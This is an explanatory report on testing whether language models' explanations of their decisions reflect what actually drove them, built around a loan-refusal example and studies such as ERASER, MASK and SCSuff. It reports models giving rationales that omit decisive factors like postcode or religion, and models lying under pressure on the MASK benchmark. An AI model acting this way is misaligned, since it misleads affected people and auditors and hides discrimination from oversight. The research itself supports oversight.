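# Judging a language model's explanations by what the model itself believes

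## What it means to judge an explanation by the model's beliefs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text before it. The two main kinds of explanation it can give for its decisions are a *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, and a *post-hoc rationale*, a justification it writes afterwards. People use both to find faults in a model's behaviour and to decide whether to trust its output. Both uses assume that the explanation is related to how the model reached its answer.

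That presupposition can fail. A post-hoc rationale comes from a separate computation that starts with the answer already given, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the decision. The model may build a plausible story from the answer. A chain of thought is more likely to reflect what drove the answer, since the model writes it first and then answers with that text in its context. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when a model needs its written reasoning to solve a task, that reasoning may leave out some of what the model used. So for both kinds of explanation, we have to ask whether the text reports what produced the answer.

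### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications. The model refuses a loan to an applicant with a lot of debt relative to their income. It explains that the debt is too high, which is a fair description of the applicant's finances. A member of staff then resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, and the model approves it. The model also approves a version with the original postcode and a smaller debt. The refusal therefore depended on both the postcode and the debt, but the model's explanation mentioned only the debt.

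The omission matters because a postcode can stand in for a trait such as racial origin. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns that people from one postcode tend to default. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing its residents harms people of that origin, even though the training data contained nothing about skin colour. An applicant who reads only "your debt is too high" has no reason to suspect this kind of discrimination.

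Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models act as loan officers on synthetic applications, and varied one attribute at a time. In one pair of applications, identical except for a sentence about religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 (an Anthropic model from 2025) rejected one and approved the other. It justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. The average effect was small, with the model approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications. In the cases where the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "unverbalized bias" for any systematic influence that the reasoning does not cite, whether or not it is unfair or deliberately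 hidden.

We can ask whether the sentence "the debt is too high" is true, whether it would persuade a reader, whether the model itself believes it, and whether that belief affected the decision. These questions can have different answers, as the versions of the loan case in the table show. In every row, the model refuses the loan and cites only the debt.

| What happened | True? | Persuasive? | Believed by the model? | Did the belief affect the answer? | Left out |
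|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debt is high, and debt and postcode both decide the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The postcode |
| The debt is modest, but the model misreads a figure and refuses for that reason alone | No | Yes, until someone checks the figure | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The debt is high and the model registers it, but it would refuse this postcode at any level of debt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The postcode |
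| The debt is high, but the model takes it to be ordinary, refuses because of the postcode, and offers debt as a stock reason | Yes | Yes | No | No | The postcode |

When the model misreads the figure, its explanation is false but still a good guide to the model, because an engineer can learn from it exactly what to fix. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an explanation of a wrong answer can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind it. When the postcode alone decided the answer, the explanation is true, and an auditor who checked it against the application would find nothing wrong. In the original refusal, the answer to all four questions is "yes", but the explanation still misleads because the questions concern only the reason the model gave. Judging an explanation therefore means checking the stated reasons against the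 model's beliefs, and also checking whether the beliefs that decided the answer appear among the stated reasons.

### Faithfulness

The quality being judged here is usually called *faithfulness*. The usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people, and they worried that researchers kept conflating the two. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to the explanations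 that language models write about themselves. They argued that the demand for user-friendly systems pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Scoring an explanation against the reasons a person would give measures its plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information, and a critic will always be able to find some input where the two diverge. Since no explanation is perfectly faithful, it can be more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

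They acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. They found that researchers relied in practice on unstated assumptions, such as that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this assumption fails for language models, which can change their answer when someone deletes a comma. From here on, this report uses a slightly looser definition, in which faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the model's output. Describing what produced the output in terms of the model's beliefs is one way to make this definition specific enough to test.

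### What "belief" can mean

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief that would settle the question. Representationalists look to the internal states that carry a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by how it shows up in behaviour. Researchers have developed versions of both approaches for language models.

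*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a model's internal representation as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The paper focuses on internal representations partly because it is hard to learn a model's beliefs by offering it bets, as an economist can with people, when the model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers can also inspect and alter every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a person.

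*Accuracy* requires that the beliefs a researcher decodes from the representation are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should be part of why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is a weak guide because, on settled facts, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and with being believed by most Westerners, and a method can track either of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a decoding method that Azaria and Mitchell built on accuracy alone. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the method's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

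*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, stay the same when sentences are rephrased, and extend to combinations of sentences. A model decoded as believing that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author should also be decoded as believing the sentence that joins the two claims. *Uniformity* requires that one decoding method works across subjects, from cities to numbers to the qualities of job applicants. This condition is partly for the researcher's convenience, since it would let someone read the model's beliefs on questions where nobody knows the truth. *Use* requires that the model draws on the representation when it produces text. A researcher can test this by altering the representation mid-computation, so that a truth registers as a falsehood, and checking whether the answers get worse in the expected way.

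Of the four conditions, use bears most directly on explanations. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief partly because a hiring model could rely on race or gender while justifying its recommendations on other grounds. When they wrote, it was an open question whether any model met the conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested the conditions and found strong accuracy and use in large models, moderate coherence, and uniformity when the decoder's training data were diverse.

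The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the opposite approach. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he says that believing something, like being an extravert, consists in a stable pattern of acting and reacting, whatever machinery lies underneath. His full account includes conscious experience, so for machines he defines a thinner notion, "belief\*", that leaves out consciousness. A language model believes\* a claim if it would consistently affirm the claim when asked, often rely on it when answering related questions, rarely deny it, draw the obvious inferences from it, and keep doing all this unless given new evidence. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then cobalt a few lines later in the same reply. Schwitzgebel concluded that models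 of that time mostly fell short of belief\*, except on widely shared knowledge such as the capital of France.

Later evidence is more favorable to the idea that models have beliefs, at least over short stretches. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

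A model's beliefs can change over a long conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found lines of conversation that led every model they tested to reverse or suspend even basic commitments, though some newer models held out longer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured across 12 models how well a belief survives when the model takes on other claims it does not reject. Even among beliefs that a model held with equal confidence, the less stable ones generally shifted more under repeated challenge. These findings count against treating a model's beliefs as lasting convictions, but they matter much less for testing an explanation, which only requires knowing what the model believed when it made the decision, such as refusing a loan.

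As a working definition, an *inferred belief* is what a model takes to be true, as estimated from its behaviour or internal computations by a stated procedure. A *decisive belief* is an inferred belief that would have changed the answer if it had been different. These definitions don't assume that either Herrmann and Levinstein's view or Schwitzgebel's is correct, or that the model is conscious. Being decisive is narrower than meeting the condition of use, because a model may use a belief about debt across thousands of applications and still refuse one applicant for other reasons. An inferred belief is only as reliable as the procedure used to estimate it, and two procedures may give different results for the same model.

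### What the beliefs are about, and how to find them

In the loan case, the model could hold several kinds of beliefs, and an explanation can misreport any of them. It could have beliefs about the input, such as that the applicant's debt is high or that the postcode belongs to a poor district. It could also have beliefs about which considerations matter, such as how much weight the postcode deserves relative to the debt. And it may have a belief about the answer itself, perhaps settling on refusing the loan well before its written reasoning reaches that conclusion.

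A model's beliefs about what matters in a decision are the easiest to confuse with what it says about them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options that scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted a simple statistical model to the choices, with a weight for each attribute, and it correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the language models named the one that mattered most according to the weights only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni caution that their weights are a reconstruction and not the ground truth, so some of the disagreement may be due to error in the fitted model.

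The three main ways to infer beliefs like these require different access to the model. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, give the model its own explanation, have it write other inputs that could have received the same explanation, and then collect its answers to those inputs. If the model writes applications to fit "the debt is too high" and then approves half of them, the explanation lacked *sufficiency*, meaning it did not contain enough information to account for the refusal. Anyone who can prompt a model and sample its outputs can use this method.

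Query access is also enough for a *counterfactual edit*, which means changing one part of the input, such as the postcode in the loan case, to see whether the answer changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When asked whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, the model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. An edit like this shows that a feature mattered, but not what the model believed about it. In the loan case, the model might have treated the postcode as a sign of poverty, race or past defaults.

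A *probe* could help to tell those apart. It is a small predictor trained on examples to extract a piece of information from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Probing requires access to these numbers, so in practice either the model's weights must be public or its developer must be willing to run the test.

Internal access also bears on a question that queries leave open. Suppose an edit shows that the postcode changed the decision, but the explanation never mentions it. According to *What Would Falsify It?*, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used the postcode, or may have used it without naming it, and the transcript would look the same either way.

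## Why agreement with human reasons or the truth is a different test

Finding out what a model believed takes many extra queries or access to its activations. Comparing its explanation with the reasons a person would give, or with a correct solution to the problem, takes much less work. Agarwal and colleagues observed in 2024 that most evaluations of models' explanations focused on plausibility. Such comparisons are useful for some purposes, but a model can do well on them with an explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

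### Scoring an explanation against human reasons

The simplest comparison uses words that people have marked as reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which annotators had highlighted the evidence for the right answer, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. The explanations it tested were parts of the input selected by a model, so they could be scored by comparing the model's words with the annotators' words. One score, *intersection over union*, is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Another, *F1*, combines precision (the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked) with recall (the share of the annotators' words that the model also selected) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

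Suppose the loan application contains the phrases "owes £40,000" and "earns £25,000", and a postcode. Experienced loan officers mark the four words in those phrases as the reasons to refuse. The table shows scores for three explanations the model might give. The postcode counts as one word.

| Words the explanation marks | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "owes £40,000", "earns £25,000" | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
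| The same four words and the postcode | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The postcode only | 0/5 = 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model would refuse anyone with this postcode at any level of debt, the last explanation is the faithful one, yet it gets the lowest possible score. The first gets a perfect score for citing reasons that didn't affect the decision. If the debt and the postcode both decided the refusal, the complete explanation in the second row still scores below the one that leaves out the postcode. The scores are the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

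DeYoung and colleagues wrote that agreement with people doesn't establish whether the model relied on the marked words, so they added measures that involve the model. One of these, *comprehensiveness*, is the drop in the model's confidence when a researcher deletes the marked words. If the model is 95% confident in refusing the loan both with and without the debt and income figures, the first explanation scores zero.

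People also disagree about reasons. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority view, the average F1 ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for checking factual claims. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single reference explanation is especially misleading on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds can reach different verdicts for different reasons.

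Researchers can avoid needing a reference explanation by asking people to rate how convincing an explanation is, but the result then depends on who does the rating. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. But knowing the subject doesn't tell a rater how the model works. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, when its prediction is based on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A physician would find the cited factors medically sensible and might accept the prediction without further checks. Training on human feedback also favours replies that evaluators find coherent, so ratings reward a quality that developers already train for.

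For problems with a known solution, another language model can judge the explanation. It receives the problem, a correct solution and the explanation, and checks whether the steps are valid. This judge may catch mistakes that a human rater would miss, but it has no more information about how the first model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, 120, and then written out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 because that is how people explain factorials. A judge would accept the explanation whether or not the model had used those steps to get the answer.

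### Evidence that the two standards come apart

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the words in an input by their importance to a model. One used attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each word contributes to later processing. Another, LIME, repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The attention rankings agreed better with the human annotations than LIME's did on five of the seven datasets. But on all seven, deleting the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than deleting the words ranked highest by attention. The models were much smaller than today's, and outside procedures produced the rankings, so the result doesn't show how well language models explain themselves. It does show that a method chosen for its agreement with people can reveal less about the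 model than an alternative.

*ERASER* and similar benchmarks treat human annotations as the ideal explanations, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that an explanation close to the human one may still not be comprehensive, and may not give the model enough to reach the same prediction. The words that justify an answer to a person may differ from the ones a particular model needs.

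In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested language models' explanations of their own outputs. They used models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some objective and some subjective. The words the models picked out as important largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully or accurately follow the models' decisions. Randl and colleagues interpret these explanations as the model's "guess", based on its training data, at what an explanation should be. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, found the same gap in three smaller models on two tasks.

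They also asked the models for counterfactual explanations, which are edited inputs that would change the model's answer. These often looked sensible too, but some didn't change the answer when the researchers tried them. Unlike a list of important words, a proposed edit is easy to check, so Randl and colleagues had the model generate many varied candidates and kept those that worked. On average, this took a sixteenth of the time SHAP needed. SHAP is a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to an output.

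The most detailed comparison of the two standards comes from Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model classified a text, tried to change its own classification by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited version. They measured faithfulness as the *flip rate*, the share of edits that changed the classification, and human alignment as the share of the edits that fell on words the ERASER annotators had marked.

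They also tried two prompts. With the plain prompt, they asked the model directly for the edit. With the rationale-guided prompt, they first asked it to list the words that had caused its answer, such as "dull" and "predictable" in a negative review, and then to change only words from that list. With Qwen 32B on film reviews, the extra step raised human alignment from 0.43 to 0.60, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. A reader who judged the edits by how well they matched human reasons would have preferred the prompt that changed the model's answer less often.

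Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that prompting for a rationale first makes explanations more human-aligned but less faithful. This held on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, however, the flip rate was lower than with the plain prompt in nine and higher in eleven. If we average their figures over all 20, human alignment rose from 0.40 to 0.46, while the flip rate went from 62% to 63%. So the study is stronger evidence that human alignment can improve without faithfulness improving than that improving one generally reduces the other.

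Larger models did better on both measures. Averaged over the prompts, the flip rate for Llama models on film reviews rose from 4% at 1 billion parameters to 89% at 70 billion, and human alignment rose from 0.33 to 0.50. With each doubling in size, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points and human alignment by about 3 points.

In both tasks, a competent model has good reason to rely on the same evidence as a person. A reviewer's choice of adjectives, for example, does indicate whether they liked the film. The result is therefore weak support for using human alignment as an easy substitute for faithfulness, even when choosing between models. The substitute fails when a model relies on something that people would not mark, and those are the cases an auditor of loan decisions is looking for.

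The flip rate is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Replacing "dull" with "wonderful" may change the classification even if the model based its original answer on another word. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also reports that models asked for such edits trade off changing the answer against keeping the edit small.

### Comparing statements with beliefs instead of facts

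Checking an explanation against the truth has a similar problem, because a model can say something false that it believes, or something true that it doesn't. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model believes what it says separately from whether what it says is true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a factual question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by asking it to write material for someone who would benefit from the falsehood. Separate neutral prompts elicit an answer about the same fact without that incentive.

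Ren and colleagues find the model's belief by asking the neutral question three times. For yes/no claims, they add two indirect questions whose answers should be consistent with the answer to the neutral one. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, the model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. If it says the rate was above 5% while believing it was below, the test counts the true statement as a lie.

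Accuracy and honesty turned out to be quite different. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The leading models of early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Later models have done far better, with a top score of 96% on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples. That score is the share of examples without a lie, so it also includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

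Part of this method also works for explanations. If a model refuses a loan because "the debt is too high", a researcher can show it the same application in a fresh conversation, where it has no decision to defend, and ask in several ways whether the debt is high. If the model consistently calls the debt ordinary, it gave a reason it doesn't believe. The researcher can find this out without deciding what level of debt is too high. But the fresh conversation must include the whole application, because leaving out details could change the model's belief.

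In about a quarter of the benchmark's private examples, the pressure prompt itself supplies the relevant facts, and Scale Labs uses no belief questions for those examples. This shortcut assumes that the model has taken in what it was told. It would be risky here, because a model might misread a figure in a loan application.

Even a perfect belief test would show only that the model was sincere about the reason it gave, and that reason may still have made no difference to the decision. Asking the model neutrally whether the postcode mattered doesn't solve the problem, because the reply is another explanation that needs checking. By contrast, its answer to a neutral question about the poverty rate is direct evidence of what the model believes the rate is.

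Omissions are another difficulty. In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its developers acknowledged that their test marks lies of omission as evasion, even though these can also manipulate what a user believes. The main fault in an explanation is often an omission, as it was in the original loan refusal. "Lie" is also a poor word for many unfaithful explanations, because lying requires an intent to mislead, and a model may leave out the postcode without that intent.

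### When truth or human agreement is the right standard

Sometimes it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues used the factorial example to make this point about teaching. A student who wants to understand 5! learns nothing from hearing that the model remembered the answer, and seeing the multiplication helps more. Similarly, if every step of a proof follows from the ones before, the proof establishes its conclusion even if the model guessed the result first and worked backwards. The right test here is whether the steps are valid, which a faithful account of the guess wouldn't show.

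A legal duty to give reasons may require either a valid justification for a decision or the reasons actually behind it. If the legal question is only whether a refusal is justified under the lender's published rules, high debt may be a valid reason however the model reached its decision. If the question is which reasons the lender acted on, or whether it discriminated, a justification that played no part in the decision doesn't answer it. Agarwal and colleagues treat faithfulness as a fundamental requirement in finance and law, which is too broad because duties of the first kind don't require it.

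Herrewijnen and colleagues, in a position paper of July 2026, argue more generally for judging explanations by their use. They describe models' explanations as plausible, "questionably faithful" and potentially very useful, and they doubt that existing tests can settle whether the explanations are faithful. One reason is that a model may still predict a sentiment after a researcher deletes every word that expresses one. They propose also asking whether an explanation is *actionable*, meaning that it helps people make informed decisions and take effective action.

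For example, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor, who can assess each argument on its merits. Several models could also contribute competing arguments. Models could translate the output of technical explanation methods into plain language too, if someone checks the translation. To test whether explanations are useful, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest comparing people's decisions with and without them on accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly override the model.

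They call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and even say that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for their own medical example, since a sound argument for a diagnosis remains sound however the model came to write it. The claim is much more convincing when the model makes the decision. A loan officer who weighs the model's arguments and decides for herself can ignore where they came from. But an applicant whom the model has refused needs to know what caused the refusal, because paying off the debt won't help if the cause was the postcode.

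## Testing an explanation on inputs the model itself generates

We can test whether "the debt is too high" is sufficient to explain a refusal by looking at how the model treats other applicants with high debt. Researchers first developed tests of sufficiency for explanations that select words from the input.

### Sufficiency for selected words

ERASER has a sufficiency score alongside its comprehensiveness score. To compute it, a researcher deletes everything except the selected words and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the score is

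SUFF = s(x) − s(x^R)

where s(x) is the model's confidence given the whole input x, and s(x^R) is its confidence given only the selected words R. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model is 95% confident in refusing the full application. If it is still 90% confident when it sees only "owes £40,000" and "earns £25,000", the score is 0.05. If the postcode was doing most of the work and confidence drops to 40%, the score is 0.55. As *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) puts it, the score captures the effect of the context outside the selected words.

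Four words on their own don't look like a loan application, and this distorts the score. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine a model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word mattered, a researcher replaces it with a blank placeholder and looks at the change in the prediction. But the placeholder never appeared in training, so the model can't have learned how to respond to it. Its response depends largely on design choices and the random numbers it started from, so these affect the score too.

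To teach the model to handle such inputs, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example, with the same label but most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and it changed some explanation scores a lot. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they sampled many small sets of words for each input and kept the best-scoring set. The average sufficiency score was about −1.5 points for ordinary models, meaning that they were slightly more confident with a fraction of the words than with all of them. For the retrained models, it was 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words that pushes confidence to an extreme. On the other datasets they report, the same search gave the two kinds of model much more similar sufficiency scores.

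Retraining isn't much help for testing a model already in use, because it produces a different model. Hase and colleagues point out that scores from a separate model trained to evaluate explanations may likewise not reflect the model that made the decision. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler method that randomly blanks out parts of each word's numerical representation, keeping more of the representation for words that the explanation marks as important. But an explanation that gives every word a high score keeps more of the input, and may do better for that reason alone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, still describes unfamiliar inputs as a major concern for tests that alter inputs without retraining.

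### From selected words to free text

Deleting the rest of the input makes even less sense when the explanation is in the model's own words. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The explanation was written to complement the question. A model that sees only the explanation and the options has to solve a different task, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that the explanation was poor.

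Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by testing explanations on complete inputs. They start from another way to describe when selected words are sufficient: with those words held fixed, the model's output should be the same for every other input that contains them as it was for the original. For free-text explanations, they instead consider other inputs that could have the same explanation. A catalogue page from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar earlier test by Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) that checks whether inputs with matching explanations get consistent outcomes.

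In symbols, let P(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. An explanation e of the answer to x is sufficient if, for every possible answer y,

P(y | x) = the average of P(y | x′) over inputs x′ that fit e

The average gives more weight to the more probable inputs. This definition doesn't mention the correct answer. Some researchers use "sufficient" differently. In *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), a sufficient explanation is one that can justify the correct answer. For Nguyen and colleagues, an explanation of a mistaken refusal can be fully sufficient, as long as the model would refuse other applications that fit the explanation just as often.

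### Why sufficiency depends on the input distribution

The average in this definition is taken over an *input distribution*, which specifies the possible inputs and how probable each one is. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the same explanation can be sufficient under one input distribution and insufficient under another, unless the model's output is constant given the explanation.

To see how this happens in the loan case, suppose the model refuses high-debt applicants with probability 0.95 if they live in a certain postcode and 0.30 if they live elsewhere, and that nothing else about them matters. It refuses someone from that postcode and explains that the debt is too high. This explanation fits all high-debt applications, and their average probability of refusal depends on what share of them come from that postcode.

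A standard way to measure the gap between two probability distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. With two possible answers, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the probability of refusal for the original application and q is the average for the applications that fit the explanation. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats. If half of the applicants with high debt live in the postcode, q is (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625, and the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.625) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.375), or about 0.30 nats.

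| Share of high-debt applicants who live in the postcode | Average probability of refusal | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.950 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.885 | 0.03 nats |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.30 nats |
| 10% | 0.365 | 0.78 nats |

The model, the applicant and the explanation are the same in every row. Changing only the other applicants takes the explanation from perfectly sufficient to badly insufficient.

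If the inputs that fit an explanation lead to different outputs, whether the explanation is sufficient depends on how we weight them. We can make it sufficient by putting all the probability on inputs that lead to the original output, or insufficient by moving the probability to the others. If all the inputs lead to the same output, the weighting makes no difference. This would be true of an explanation that cited both the high debt and the postcode, because the model has a 0.95 probability of refusing each applicant who fits it.

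In the first row of the table, "the debt is too high" would be sufficient even if debt had no effect on the decision. If everyone with high debt lives in the postcode, knowing that someone has high debt is enough to know that they live there. So a sufficient explanation carries enough information to account for the output, but the reason it gives may not have influenced that output.

Averaging can also hide differences. Suppose the model refuses high-debt applicants from another postcode with probability 0.625, and we test the explanation for one of them on an equal mix of the two groups above. The average refusal probability in the mix is also 0.625, so the divergence is zero, even though the postcode matters a great deal. If we calculate the divergence for each group first and then average, we get 0.36 nats.

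### How SCSuff works

For a loan model, a researcher could take the input distribution from the bank's records. But for most of the questions people ask a language model, there is no obvious list of the other inputs that might have come up. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the model supply them. They call the resulting goal *self-consistent sufficiency*, and their measure of it is SCSuff. Nguyen and colleagues set out the procedure in slides for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference:

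1. The model answers the original input, for example by refusing an application.
2. A second prompt asks it to explain the answer.
3. A third prompt, the "alteration prompt", gives it the explanation and has it write alternative inputs.
4. The model answers each alternative input, using the same task prompt as in the first step.
5. The researcher compares the distribution of these new answers with the original one.

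If the explanation is "the debt is too high", the model writes new applications from people with high debt. It has to choose everything the explanation leaves open, including the applicant's postcode and job and the size of the loan. Nguyen and colleagues take these choices to capture the model's beliefs about possible inputs. A model that associates high debt with one postcode would presumably put many of the new applicants there.

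There is a good argument for using the model's own assumptions. Any short explanation relies on things the speaker takes for granted, and it seems unfair to fault the model for leaving out something that follows from its explanation under those assumptions. This makes the test lenient, but according to the slides, explanations are insufficient "even in this favorable setting".

However, readers of the explanation may not share the model's assumptions. If the model generates only applicants from the one postcode, "the debt is too high" passes with a divergence of zero. But if only 10% of the bank's real applicants with high debt live there, its divergence on the bank's records is 0.78 nats. An auditor who wants to know whether the explanation would mislead real applicants should use the records, and can use the model's own inputs to check whether the explanation is accurate even under the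 model's assumptions.

SCSuff also doesn't require a researcher to guess what the explanation might have left out. The slides contrast it with targeted tests, such as adding a hint that points to a wrong answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. These tests only detect failures involving the features that researchers chose to test. Someone who varies the age and gender of loan applicants may never discover that the postcode matters. A model that writes whole applications will vary the postcode without being asked, unless it assumes that all the applications share one.

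A second alternative is to compare which parts of the input influenced the answer with which parts influenced the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* that estimating these influences takes a lot of computation, which has limited such evaluations to small datasets. Nguyen and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't directly assess the text of the explanation. If the postcode influenced both the refusal and the wording of the explanation, the two sets of influences could match well even though the explanation never mentions a postcode.

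### What Nguyen and colleagues found

The main finding is that language models' explanations are generally insufficient. Strict sufficiency requires two distributions to match exactly, which few explanations of any kind would achieve. SCSuff is therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for classifying them as sufficient or insufficient. Sufficiency also varied with the input distribution in the experiments, supporting the theorem.

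SCSuff agreed with targeted tests in the cases where both could be used, as we should expect if it works. When a hint decided the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the inputs that the model writes from the explanation will mostly lack the hint, so many of the answers should change. The agreement is reassuring, but SCSuff's main advantage is detecting omissions that nobody thought to test for, and the agreement doesn't show how well it does that.

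SCSuff scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy, or the entropy of its output, which measures how uncertain the model is between possible answers. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier abstract of the same work, described SCSuff as "uncorrelated" with size, accuracy and uncertainty, and concluded that improving it would take more than scaling or ordinary performance gains. The slides still say that scaling doesn't improve it, but the weaker wording in the final abstract is compatible with a small benefit from scale.

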